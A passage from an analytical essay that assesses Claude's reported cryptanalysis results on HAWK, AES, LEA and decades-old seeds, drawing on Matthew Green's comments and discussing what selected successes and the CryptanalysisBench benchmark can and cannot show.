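The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the two July results differed greatly in quality. He considered the HAWK attack meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very probably will not become one. He found the AES result much less interesting. It improves modestly on work from 2013 and still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it to confirm that the theoretical improvement holds in practice.

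Green also noted that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, a kind of work he thought AI does especially well. He was impressed by how little expert guidance it had needed, but he did not think the models were superhuman cryptanalysts. In his experience, they could be very helpful for part of a research problem and then suddenly become useless, though they were getting further before that happened.

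Anthropic concluded that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The HAWK attack supports this better than the AES attack does, but two selected successes cannot show how often Claude reaches that level. Anthropic also reported other results, including an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack was far from practical. Anthropic also worked with academics from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that others can use to measure how well models attack ciphers. A score on a fixed set of problems is a better guide to general ability than a list of successes, because it includes the failures.

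Green's point about HAWK weakens the sceptical argument that tracing the seeds was trivial because Claude used textbook tools. If Claude can overturn two years of expert review with known tools, using such tools on the seeds does not make that result trivial. Much useful research consists of noticing that an old method applies to a new problem.

### What the seed result is evidence for

The seeds certainly had an origin, and nobody had designed them to conceal it, whereas a better attack on HAWK might not have existed, and its designers had done their best to make sure that it didn't. Success with the seeds is therefore little evidence that Claude can find a flaw in a system that experts built to resist attack, but the July results are direct evidence that it can.

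The seed result does show skill at technical detective work. Claude worked out what sort of program had probably produced a set of numbers almost thirty years earlier, knew the software of the period well enough to test the idea, and chose suitable methods when the first test did not go far enough. It appears to have done this with little or no help. Someone who has an old program's output but has lost the source code now has good reason to ask an AI model about it, particularly if an exact match would confirm the answer.

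The evidence that Claude can avoid a mistake made by a whole field is weaker. It did so here, but perhaps only because the question was worded without the mistake, and its first response to AES repeated the field's pessimism.

The result provides almost no evidence of how well Claude does when nothing confirms a correct guess. The skipped candidates come closest to that situation, and neither Claude nor the people who later worked on them have convincingly explained why they were skipped.
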